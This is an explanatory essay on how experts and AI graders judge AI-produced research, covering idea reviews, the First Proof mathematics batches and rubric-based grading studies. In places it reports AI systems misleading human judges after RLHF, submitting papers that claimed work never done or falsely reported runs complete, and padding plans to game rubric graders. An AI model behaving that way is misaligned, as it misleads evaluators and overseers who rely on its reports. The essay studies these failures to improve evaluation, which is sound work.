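The most direct test of expert judgement on AI work comes from two experiments at Stanford University. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto collected research ideas on language models from 49 researchers and from an AI system. They used a language model to rewrite all the ideas in the same style, so that reviewers couldn't easily guess which ideas came from the AI. Then 79 researchers scored the ideas, rating the AI ideas as more novel, with an average of 5.6 out of 10 against 4.8 for the human ideas, and as slightly less feasible. The reviewers' agreement was poor, at 56% on a measure where chance gives 50%.

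Judging an idea's novelty partly means guessing how the work will turn out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers randomly assigned ideas from the first experiment to 43 experts, who each spent over 100 hours carrying out the project and wrote a four-page paper. Other researchers reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas' advantage disappeared, and on several measures the human ideas came out ahead. With only 43 projects, this doesn't establish that the human ideas were better, but it does show that experts who read the proposals had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones. Reviewers of a proposal have to imagine whether a promised improvement will materialise, while reviewers of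 a finished paper can see the results, the weak comparisons and the costs.

Chen and colleagues asked their 105 experts to judge only proposals, so they describe their ranking as one of preferences at the proposal stage. Nobody knows whether the top-ranked systems' ideas work. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system can do research should have experts judge completed projects, if the budget allows.

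### Fluency, length and confidence

People tend to think better of work that is well presented. In a 1973 experiment, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to give a charming lecture, full of contradictions and invented words, on the use of game theory in training doctors. They introduced him as Dr Fox, an authority on the subject. The audiences of psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, who were not experts in game theory, gave him favourable ratings. Someone evaluating an AI can easily run into the same problem by choosing judges from a neighbouring field.

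Similar effects occur with AI output:

- **Length.** In 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena estimated how much the style of an answer affected the votes. Length had the largest effect, and some small models, such as GPT-4o mini, fell in the ranking once they corrected for style.
- **Confidence.** Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write more or less assertively. Paid raters noticed fewer of the factual errors in assertive answers.
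- **Polish.** In the lung-cancer study, access to the package raised one model's score from non-expert reviewers by 1.68 points, while the experts saw no improvement at all. Yao and colleagues suggest that the package made the work better organised and more readable but left its scientific weaknesses in place. This comparison rests on only three outputs, so it is no more than an illustration.

Most of this evidence comes from the public or paid raters. Experts probably resist such effects better in their own subject, but there is less research on them, and they too are often short of time.

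A model can learn to exploit these biases without any intent to deceive. Developers commonly train language models to produce what human raters reward, so if raters reward confident answers whether or not they are right, the model learns to sound confident. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human preferences or a substitute for them, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming. Some of the trained model's faulty programs passed the evaluators' simple tests and were harder to read.

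This is gaming, just as exploiting a scoring program is, and it is harder to see because the judges feel that they have checked. Evaluators can reduce it by setting a length limit, rewriting all submissions in one style, as Si and colleagues did, and giving judges enough time and the means to run code or look up sources. Rewriting hides how clear the original was, though, and clear writing is part of the job in many professions. A panel could score the original for presentation and the rewritten version for substance.

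### Weighting experts by their record

If some experts are more accurate than others, it makes sense to give the more accurate ones more weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, described a systematic way to do this in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Besides the real questions, the experts answer calibration questions from their field, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of being below, one that it is equally likely to be above or below, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

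With 20 calibration questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should have about one true value below the low number, nine between the low and middle numbers, nine between the middle and high numbers, and one above the high number. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss this pattern by at least as much as the expert being scored. The table gives the score for three imaginary experts, using the standard chi-squared approximation.

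| True values in the four parts | Inside the expert's range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 8, 1 | 18 of 20 | 0.97 |
| 2, 8, 7, 3 | 15 of 20 | 0.27 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

An expert could get a good calibration score just by giving very wide ranges, so a second score rewards narrow ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a threshold get no weight. Narrowness scores usually differ far less between experts than calibration scores do, so the third expert in the table would have almost no influence, however precise the answers sounded.

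Researchers have used the method on problems including volcanic eruptions, nuclear safety and the melting of ice sheets. Colson and Cooke (2017) tested it on 33 studies, setting the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and checking them on the rest. On the combined score, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights did somewhat better on calibration alone.

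Critics doubt that the gain from weighting experts unequally is worth the effort. Clemen (2008) tested the weights from an earlier group of studies on questions that had not been used to set them, and found no consistent advantage over equal weights. Cooke and his colleagues replied that Clemen's procedure, which left out one question at a time, was biased against their method. Bolger and Rowe (2015) also argued that the case for unequal weights was weak. With only 10 or 20 calibration questions, luck has a large effect on the scores, and one or two experts can end up with nearly all the weight. The calibration questions must also resemble the real ones, or the weights will favour experts with the wrong kind of knowledge.

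For AI evaluation, the method fits best where experts predict a number that someone can later check, as in the FluidFlower forecasts, where the groups' ranges were too narrow. It doesn't directly apply to marking an essay, but an organiser can adapt the idea by slipping in some work whose quality is already known, such as a proof with a subtle error or an old research proposal whose results the judges haven't seen. A judge who praises the faulty proof gives the organiser reason to doubt their other marks. Given the dispute over weights, it is probably wiser to use such items to screen out careless judges than to calculate exact weights for the others.

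### When judgement is the only standard

Expert intuition is reliable if the subject has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback, according to a 2009 paper by Kahneman and Klein that Goldfarb and colleagues cite. A programmer soon learns whether code works, but a reviewer who rejects a research proposal seldom learns whether it would have succeeded. This may be one reason reviewers were poor at predicting how the AI ideas would turn out.

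This criticism applies when experts predict something that other evidence could eventually settle. It does not apply when they judge whether a theorem is interesting, a history of a war is fair, or an article deserves publication, because there is no further outcome to predict. Mathematicians who referee a proof, as in First Proof, can point to the step that fails, but they have no such test for whether the result was worth proving. If the question is whether editors would publish an AI system's article, their decision is the outcome being measured.

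When expert judgement is the standard, some of the disagreement between experts reflects the work itself. If six out of ten good editors would publish an article written by an AI system, reporting only the majority verdict, "publishable", makes it look the same as an article that all ten would publish.

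## How is an expert-judged challenge run in practice?

First Proof tests whether AI systems can prove research-level mathematical statements. Mathematicians supply problems they have solved but not published, AI systems write proofs, and other mathematicians judge them. The organisers ran three rounds in 2026. They started with almost no rules and added most of the rules after seeing what went wrong.

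### A first round without grades

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine other mathematicians published, in *First Proof*, ten questions from their own research. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online. The mathematicians posted their answers in encrypted form and gave anyone interested about a week to try the questions. They had no funding for the project and no formal grading scheme. They warned that the set should not be considered a benchmark, partly because ten questions were too few.

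It was hard to tell which solutions were correct. A question can have several valid proofs or counterexamples, so an expert in the field has to follow each new argument rather than just compare it with the question author's solution. The Harvard Mathematics Department says some solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". Entrants weren't always sure of their own results. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos claimed two AI solutions in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* but described them as still "under audit".

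It was also hard to establish how much of the work the AI systems had done. Entrants ran their own systems, and although the organisers asked for complete transcripts, they didn't enforce any rules. Scientific American reported that several entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI's description of its own attempt as having "limited human supervision". OpenAI staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked fruitful in earlier attempts. Even a small hint like this can matter a lot, because a large part of a mathematician's skill is recognising which failed approach deserves another try.

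### Choosing the problems

For the second batch, from March to June 2026, the organisers set up a nonprofit foundation, ran all the systems themselves and recruited referees. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level problems, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians for problems that needed a non-standard idea and had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September, and not to show their problems to an AI system outside a controlled setting. One expert then refereed each human proof, and some contributors revised theirs as a result.

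Before anyone knew the results, each contributor also pre-registered a statement of what was new in the proof, how the proof worked and how hard the problem was. This makes it harder for people to decide afterwards that any problem an AI system solved must have been easy. Richard Schwartz, who contributed a problem about Möbius bands, wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems solved it, all by adapting the proof in a paper he had published on a closely related problem.

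The statements also suggest that the time people spend on a problem is a poor guide to how hard it will be for an AI system. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy worked for four or five months on the research behind Problem 6, and two of the three systems that answered it gave essentially flawless proofs. Larry Guth estimated that he spent a third of his working time over about two weeks on Problem 4, and no system made substantial progress on it.

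Before the final selection, contributors tried their problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. They used a service that kept the companies from retaining any data. The organisers wanted to check that the models could understand each problem, and that neither a standard method nor a closely related published result would solve it. They discarded two problems because the answer followed quickly from existing literature. None of the models solved any of the ten problems the organisers chose.

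### Running the systems

Entrants had to submit code that used only publicly available models. The code received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to produce proofs of at most 12 pages each, without further human input. The organisers ran each system on a fresh cloud computer under their own account and kept the logs. The systems could fetch research papers from the internet.

This largely solved the problem of hidden human help. It also meant companies couldn't enter unreleased models, so the results cover only models that were public at the time, which may not have been the best that existed.

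Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt per problem. The other three were university harnesses, which call a model many times to develop and check a proof.

### Refereeing

The contributors suggested referees, and the organisers recruited 30, three for each problem. Editors replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and assigned two or three referees to each solution. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June. They could ask each other clarifying mathematical questions, but had to make their own judgements. They gave the most weight to correctness, and also assessed novelty, exposition and citations.

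There were four possible verdicts:

- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreements are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** the proof has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but a flaw in carrying it out needs significant work.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two counted as passes, so the line between minor and major revisions mattered most. When referees asked where it lay, the organisers told them that revisions were minor if they wouldn't need to review the correction because they were confident a mathematician in the field could fix the error.

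Referees can decide whether they need to see a correction more easily than they can decide how serious an error is. If a proof omits a case that any specialist could fill in within an hour, the referee doesn't need to see that case, and the proof passes. If the proof relies on a claim that is probably true but needs a new argument, the referee would have to check that argument, so the proof fails even if everything else is right.

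The organisers also ruled that a comprehensible, correct solution had to receive at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. A pass therefore means the mathematics is right or nearly right, not that a journal would accept the paper. ProofCouncil, one of the university harnesses, followed Schwartz's published paper line by line in places and even copied its labels, without citing it. Its solution passed, although the organisers thought a journal would probably have rejected a human author immediately for this.

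### What the second batch found

The four systems produced 39 solutions. Editors rated five essentially flawless and 12 as needing minor revisions, so 17 passed. Three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the other 19.

| System | Main model | Passed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
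| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 (estimated) |

Together, the systems passed seven of the ten problems, but no single system passed all seven. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed the same five, although the harness cost 41 times as much to run. ProofCouncil passed two that no other system did. One was Problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, where all three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless. The proof used a different approach from the human one and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

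The other was Problem 3, which was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality always holds. The contributors suspected that it holds for probabilities up to one third, but had proved it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for a different set of values, including a family that appears to be new. It missed the contributors' main idea, a connection to a known conjecture, but all three referees recommended only minor revisions. They had to judge how much of an answer was enough, which a program with an answer key could not have done.

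Technical failures affected the counts. ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because errors from OpenAI's servers lasted longer than the harness was set to wait. The organisers thought it would plausibly have earned a flawless rating, since it had done at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's passing answer to Problem 6 came from a separate retry. The Princeton team reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to its model, so Momus's single pass probably understates its ability. With ten problems, one server error can change a score by ten percentage points, so organisers should decide in advance when a system gets a second attempt.

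Many of the failed proofs explained routine steps in meticulous detail but skipped over the hardest one, sometimes claiming that it followed from "standard arguments". Others cited papers that did not contain the result they needed. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by Guth that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. On Problem 5, it cited a real result but claimed that the result held everywhere, when it held only almost everywhere (that is, with possible exceptions on a set of size zero). The organisers noted that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

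Faults like these slow refereeing because the proof looks complete and the gap is in the part that takes the most expertise to check. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told The FAS Current, a Harvard publication, that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

### How editors handled disagreement

The editors' published summaries mention few disagreements among referees about the verdict. One referee recommended minor revisions to ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1, while the other considered it essentially flawless. The editors chose minor revisions. The referees debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 or ask for major revisions. The proof relied on a "fact" that was not in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for ways to prove it, but agreed that proving it would take substantial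 work. The editors rejected the solution.

In both cases they chose the harsher verdict, but this didn't affect whether the solution passed. The referees nearly split a third time over ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof of Problem 10. All three recommended major revisions, but one placed the proof between major revisions and outright rejection.

The referees agreed more than reviewers of papers or grant applications usually do, probably because correctness is a narrow question and the proofs varied widely in quality. The referees could also talk to each other, so their verdicts were not fully independent.

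The blinding was also incomplete, because the editors who settled the final verdicts knew which system had written each proof, although the referees didn't. The organisers published the referee reports and the editors' reasoning, so outsiders can look for favouritism. Editors could remove most of the risk by recording their final verdicts before learning which system wrote each proof.

### The third batch

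The third batch ran from August to October 2026, with human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a new version of ProofCouncil, and Siege, a harness that Anthropic supplied for Claude Opus 5.5. For the first time, one entrant used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

Thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October, and the organisers published the results on 14 October. This time the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an incorrect proof could get a negative score for correctness, while a blank or an openly partial result got zero. The scale ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval calculated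 from each count.

| System | Main model | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, with others | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |

Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. Costs also fell. First Proof (2026) reports costs of $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for Astra in its press release.

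Separate scores for citations and exposition showed weaknesses that a single verdict would have hidden. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct.

The organisers introduced negative scores so that systems would leave a problem blank rather than submit a wrong proof for referees to read. In the simplest case, a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. If a system has probability p of being right, its expected score from submitting is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it should submit only if it is more likely right than wrong. Siege left five problems blank, so it was correct on three of the five it attempted.

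But the headline count of correct solutions doesn't reward this restraint. A system that submitted three correct proofs and seven wrong ones would also have scored three out of ten. If organisers want systems to decline problems they can't solve, they should report the average score, or the number of wrong submissions, beside the count.

### How much ten problems can show

Astra's seven correct answers are a sample, and another ten problems of the same kind might have given six or eight. The 95% interval is the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a small sample, Wilson's formula gives a good approximation. If a system solves a share s of n problems, the limits are:

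(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

With s = 0.7 and n = 10, this is (0.892 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 40% to 89%. So the result is compatible with a system that solves fewer than half of such problems and with one that solves almost 90%. To estimate a success rate of 70% to within 10 points either way, the organisers would need about 80 problems, or eight batches.

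Even that interval applies only to problems chosen in the same way. The organisers selected problems for balance across fields and for short proofs, so the interval doesn't measure what share of all research mathematics a system could do.

Small differences between systems are also weak evidence. If ProofCouncil solved all seven of the problems that Astra solved in the third batch, they differed on only two, and two equally good systems would split two problems 2–0 either way half the time. Large differences are stronger evidence. ProofCouncil solved nine problems that Humanize did not, and Humanize solved none that ProofCouncil missed. Equally good systems would produce a result this one-sided on nine problems about 0.4% of the time.

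Humanize was one harness with one model, so it isn't a fair test of open-weight models in general. A score of zero also doesn't show how far behind a system is. The referees gave some indication by comparing Humanize's work with that of older models, and generally thought it less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025. The organisers plan to test open-weight and frontier systems separately in January 2027 to find out how the open-weight ones fail.

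Progress between batches is even harder to measure. First Proof reports that OpenAI's model and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems than before. OpenAI's rise from five to seven could be due to chance, since two systems with the same true success rate of 60% would differ by at least two problems about half the time. ProofCouncil's reported gain implies that it solved seven problems in the second batch, but the published decisions show six passes and one missing answer. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The organisers could rerun an older system on each new batch, as the CASP assessors did with an unchanged server, though the extra proofs would add to the referees' work.

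In February the organisers thought ten questions were too few for a benchmark. They called their next set a formal benchmark, and although the procedure had improved greatly by then, the set still had only ten questions.

### Screening, reuse and donations

Selecting problems by first trying them on current models can bias a test. Suppose two equally good models each solve a different half of a pool of problems. If the organisers remove every problem the first model solves, it will score 0% on the rest and the second will score 100%.

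In the second batch, this could have put Momus at a disadvantage because it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already failed all ten problems in the preliminary tests. The other three systems relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which the contributors had not tried because it wasn't available without data retention. The effect was probably modest, since the organisers discarded only two problems at that stage. They had good reason to run the tests, because they wanted to measure problem-solving and not the ability to find an answer in the literature. They could do this with less bias by discarding a problem only when a model finds a published shortcut, not when it solves the problem by original reasoning.

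Contamination also makes the problems much less useful once the organisers publish them. The organisers accept this so that everyone can examine the questions. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce a few suitable questions a year, so replacing them is slow. Other researchers can still run their systems on an old batch, but they seldom have 30 referees. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a run on the third batch in which a language model compared the results with the published answers, and explicitly states that these grades are not reviews of the proofs.

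AI companies help pay for the test. The first batch had no funding, but for the second the organisers sought donations from companies whose systems they were considering testing. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave money, and both had systems in the third batch. Abouzaid and colleagues say the donations are unrestricted and pay for creating problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for referees. They also say that none of the money goes to the editors or the foundation's directors. The foundation publishes its expenses.

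These are better safeguards than FrontierMath had at its launch, when many contributors didn't know that OpenAI was paying for it. A referee who doesn't know which proof came from a donor's system can hardly favour it. People could still favour a donor in decisions they make knowing whose system is involved, such as which systems to admit and whether to rerun one after a server error. The organisers could reduce that risk by writing rules for those decisions before they accept the money.

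## Can open-ended work be made checkable without an expert each time?

First Proof needed 30 referees for each of its graded batches and will need referees again for the next one. An evaluator could avoid much of this work if experts made their judgements once, before any system attempted the task, and a machine then applied them to every submission. The experts might write a rubric for an AI grader, choose unsolved problems whose answers a program can check, or state a problem formally so a computer can check the proof.

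### Setting the conditions in advance

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to grade original scientific research. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, took 15 published or recent papers of their own and proposed a follow-up study for each that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. About half of the proposals were exploratory. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, so the AI system had to work out which experiment would answer that question.

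The scientists also described what a follow-up would have to achieve to count as a success. An AI model turned their answers into a detailed task description and two rubrics, and the scientists corrected the drafts line by line, making 112 edits. One task was to choose measurements in a way that reconstructs test functions faster than two existing methods do. The draft required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five functions. The revised version defines the strongest result as a substantial speed-up on at least four of the five, meaning that the new method matches the older methods' final error with at most half the measurements. An AI grader can apply this version with much less interpretation.

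One rubric covers integrity, such as whether every number in the paper can be traced to a log. The other covers the scientist's own conditions, including the files the system must hand in and the results it must achieve. The systems receive all the conditions in advance, so they don't have to guess the grading criteria. They also receive the original paper with its code and data, and write a new paper with their own code and logs. Lee and colleagues set no time limit and relaunched systems that stopped before finishing, for up to five rounds.

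Nine systems each wrote 15 papers. GPT-6 Astra graded all 135 submissions four times, and an item counted as passed if it passed in at least three of the four gradings. To be valid, a submission had to pass every item in both rubrics. None did, and 114 failed the integrity rubric.

| System | Passed every integrity item | Handed in everything required | Met at least 90% of the success conditions | Met all of the success conditions |
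|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Six other systems | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 2 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

The paper didn't match its code in 90 submissions, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work that the system had never done. Lee and colleagues describe the 114 submissions as "not honest", but some of these failures could be mistakes. For instance, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then based its completion check on the schedule, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs were missing. A referee who read only the finished paper could easily have missed this.

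The strict pass mark explains part of the result. In 128 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate. The requirements included items many journals wouldn't ask for, such as a timestamped plan from before the experiments. Inadequate records don't fully explain the result, because no submission met all of the success conditions either. But nobody has carried out these studies yet, so there are no human papers from which to estimate how often good work would pass every item.

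Astra also graded its own papers and may have scored them too high. That would exaggerate its lead over the other systems, but it can't explain why they all failed.

### Where the grader and the scientists parted

To check the grading, Lee and colleagues gave the researchers who wrote the original papers three AI-written follow-ups each, without naming the systems that produced them. They asked whether each follow-up had met its goal, what major weaknesses a reviewer would raise, and whether its quality or impact came anywhere near the original's. They then split the answers into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubrics covered each one and, if so, whether the AI grader had reached the same verdict. The counts in the last two columns of the table are calculated from their percentages.

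| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Covered, with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet its goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 (100%) |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 (78%) |
| How good and important is the science? | 73 | 55 | 35 (48%) |

So the rubrics and the grader together reproduced less than half of what the scientists wrote about scientific quality. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story", which no rubric item covered well. Another objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this, but the grader gave the paper good marks on both, with high confidence, because the paper compared its method with several others. The scientist agreed that the paper made these comparisons, but the comparisons didn't explain why the method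 took the form it did.

The 100% in the first row needs some caution, because a grader that failed every item would also agree with every criticism. A test based on criticisms can show that a grader finds the faults experts find, but not that it avoids inventing others. The scientists were also judging papers, and most integrity failures become visible only when someone compares a paper with its code and logs. Lee and colleagues inspected the working records of 64 submissions by hand and found that in 58, the system had treated limited checks as proof that it had met the requirements, or had accepted results despite evidence against them. This makes the high failure rate more believable but doesn't confirm the individual verdicts.

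They also tested how consistently two AI graders marked the same 52 submissions in four repeated runs. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same rating all four times on 94.9% of individual items in the scientists' rubrics, compared with 89.7% for Astra. But it gave the same overall grade all four times to only 57.7% of submissions, compared with 86.5% for Astra. If failing one item fails the whole submission, inconsistent ratings on a few decisive items are worse than inconsistent ratings on many unimportant ones. Evaluators should therefore measure a grader's consistency on the verdict they plan to report.

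### Good method, wrong answer

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Pan, Panzeri and colleagues (2026), in *BIABench*, had correct answers to compare with their rubric scores. They rebuilt 16 image-analysis tasks, such as counting cells or tracking bacteria through a time-lapse recording, from published biological studies. A program compares a system's output with the ground truth from the study and assigns an outcome score from 0 to 1. Separately, an AI grader applies an expert-written rubric to the system's code, figures and report to produce a process score.

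A cell biologist reviewed 20 of these runs item by item without seeing the AI grader's decisions. They agreed on 87% of the 922 items that both decided (kappa 0.67). The AI grader passed 27% of the items the biologist failed, and failed 7% of those the biologist passed. The biologist passed far more items than they failed, so the two kinds of error partly cancelled out, and the AI grader's overall pass rate was only two percentage points too high. The grader is accurate enough to estimate an average pass rate, but a lab that relied on it to find faults would miss more than a quarter of them. Agreement also varied by topic, from a kappa of 0.87 on whether the system had understood its input to 0.47 on its choice of tools.

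Even a grader that matched the biologist perfectly could not have identified which analyses were right. Across the 20 runs, the biologist's process scores had almost no correlation with the outcome scores (−0.03). Five runs had outcome scores below 0.1, yet the biologist gave them between 0.74 and 0.82 for process. Across 282 runs, the AI grader's process scores correlated only weakly with outcome scores (0.29), and the correlation fell to 0.09 when Pan and colleagues excluded runs with outcomes near zero. Agentic-J, an agent designed for microscopy, had the highest process score of the six agents they ran on the same model, but the second-lowest outcome score.

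One biologist and 20 runs are a small sample, but the explanation is plausible. A system can choose a sensible method, document it well and still set a detection threshold that doesn't suit the images. Most of the rubric would still reward that system for its method and documentation. For work with no known answer, a high score on a rubric like this is evidence of good practice but very weak evidence that the result is correct.

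### Comparing the work with an expert's

A grader using a rubric can check correctness better with a good answer to the same task for comparison. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 older models on professional writing tasks, such as summarising legal cases and writing clinical notes. The models produced content for over 67% of the points the rubrics required, but much of it was wrong. For example, the rubric requires a legal summary to state which remedy the plaintiff wanted, and a summary might name the wrong one.

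Ruan and colleagues could detect this because they had an expert-written text for each task. One AI model extracted the information for each rubric item from the system's text, and another compared it with the expert's version. The score combined how much of the system's content the expert's text supported with how much of the expert's content the system included. The best system averaged 26.8%. A grader that only checked for the required topics would have made the systems look much better.

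The rubric for legal summaries took over ten hours of expert work, but it is used for 100 cases. It is harder to save time on the expert-written texts, since a skilled lawyer needs more than ten hours to summarise a single complex case. No such text exists for an unsolved research question.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) also uses experts' work as a standard, but scores AI work by overall preference. Professionals compare two pieces of work for the same realistic assignment, one from an AI system and one from a person in their occupation, and choose the better one without knowing which is which. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks with an automated grader designed to predict these preferences. The grader agreed with the professionals about 66% of the time, compared with about 71% agreement among the professionals themselves and about 50% expected by chance.

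The grader therefore predicted one professional's opinion nearly as well as another professional would, partly because the professionals often disagreed with each other. A grader like this is unreliable on a single piece of work, but over 220 tasks it can still show which of two systems people tend to prefer, if it isn't biased towards either.

### How a rubric becomes a target

Developers can also train a model on a rubric. An AI grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lee et al. and Pan et al. both suggest that their tests could be used for training as well as evaluation, and both have published their data. After such training, a higher score on the same rubric could mean better research or just better knowledge of what the grader rewards.

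Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, observed both effects. They trained a model to write research plans, using goals and ten-item rubrics that another AI model had extracted from published papers. The model in training was given only the goal. A frozen copy of it, made before training, was also given the rubric and graded the plan. The reward was the share of rubric items satisfied, so a plan that met seven of the ten earned 0.7.

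In early experiments, the plans became much longer, because a longer plan tends to satisfy more rubric items even if its paragraphs are no better. If each paragraph has a 10% chance of satisfying any given item, a plan with five paragraphs will satisfy about 41% of the items on average (1 − 0.9⁵), and one with 20 paragraphs will satisfy about 88%. AI graders also tend to prefer longer answers. Goel and colleagues therefore subtracted one point from the reward if a plan exceeded 750 words.

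With the limit in place, the training grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 training steps they began to diverge from those of a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the training grader's scores. The training grader also rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while the stronger one rated them as decreasingly efficient. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

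Up to that point, the training had improved the plans. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals, and preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons. The trained model had improved most on qualities that its grader could recognise. The experts found its plans sounder and better at meeting the requirements, but it won only 44% of comparisons on how clear the plans were to carry out, and 36% on feasibility.

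A stronger AI grader can alert developers to this kind of gaming, but it can't reliably replace experts. Goel and colleagues compared three AI graders with experts at choosing between two plans. GPT-5 Thinking did best, agreeing with the majority of the experts 75% of the time (kappa 0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4 agreed only 50% of the time (kappa 0.08). The AI graders agreed with each other fairly well on whether a plan covered everything in a rubric item (kappas of about 0.6), but less on whether the rationale was well justified or whether the plan overlooked a flaw (kappas below 0.35). These graders are now old, but Astra had similar difficulty judging scientific merit in Lee and colleagues' study.

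The direction of the errors also varies. In BIABench the AI grader was slightly too lenient. Goel and colleagues' graders were much stricter than the experts, accepting only 22% to 49% of the rubric items that the experts considered satisfied. The experts tended to accept an item if the plan addressed it at all. Evaluators therefore can't apply a correction from one rubric to another. Experts have to mark a sample of the work for each new rubric, and again when the systems have changed enough to fail in new ways. Keeping one rubric private and out of all training also helps, because if scores rise on the public rubric but not on the private one, gaming is a likely explanation.

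### Unsolved problems that a program can check

Some hard problems don't need a grader because their answers are easy to check. For decades mathematicians looked for three whole numbers, positive or negative, whose cubes add up to 42. Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found them in 2019, using over a million hours of computing time. The numbers have 17 digits each, but anyone with a computer can check the sum in a fraction of a second.

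Epoch AI's *Open Problems* describes a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems, each with a purpose-built program, called a verifier, that can check a proposed solution without an expert. The benchmark's main cost is paying mathematicians to devise the problems and verifiers, which takes a lot of work. Once these exist, Epoch AI can test as many systems as it likes.

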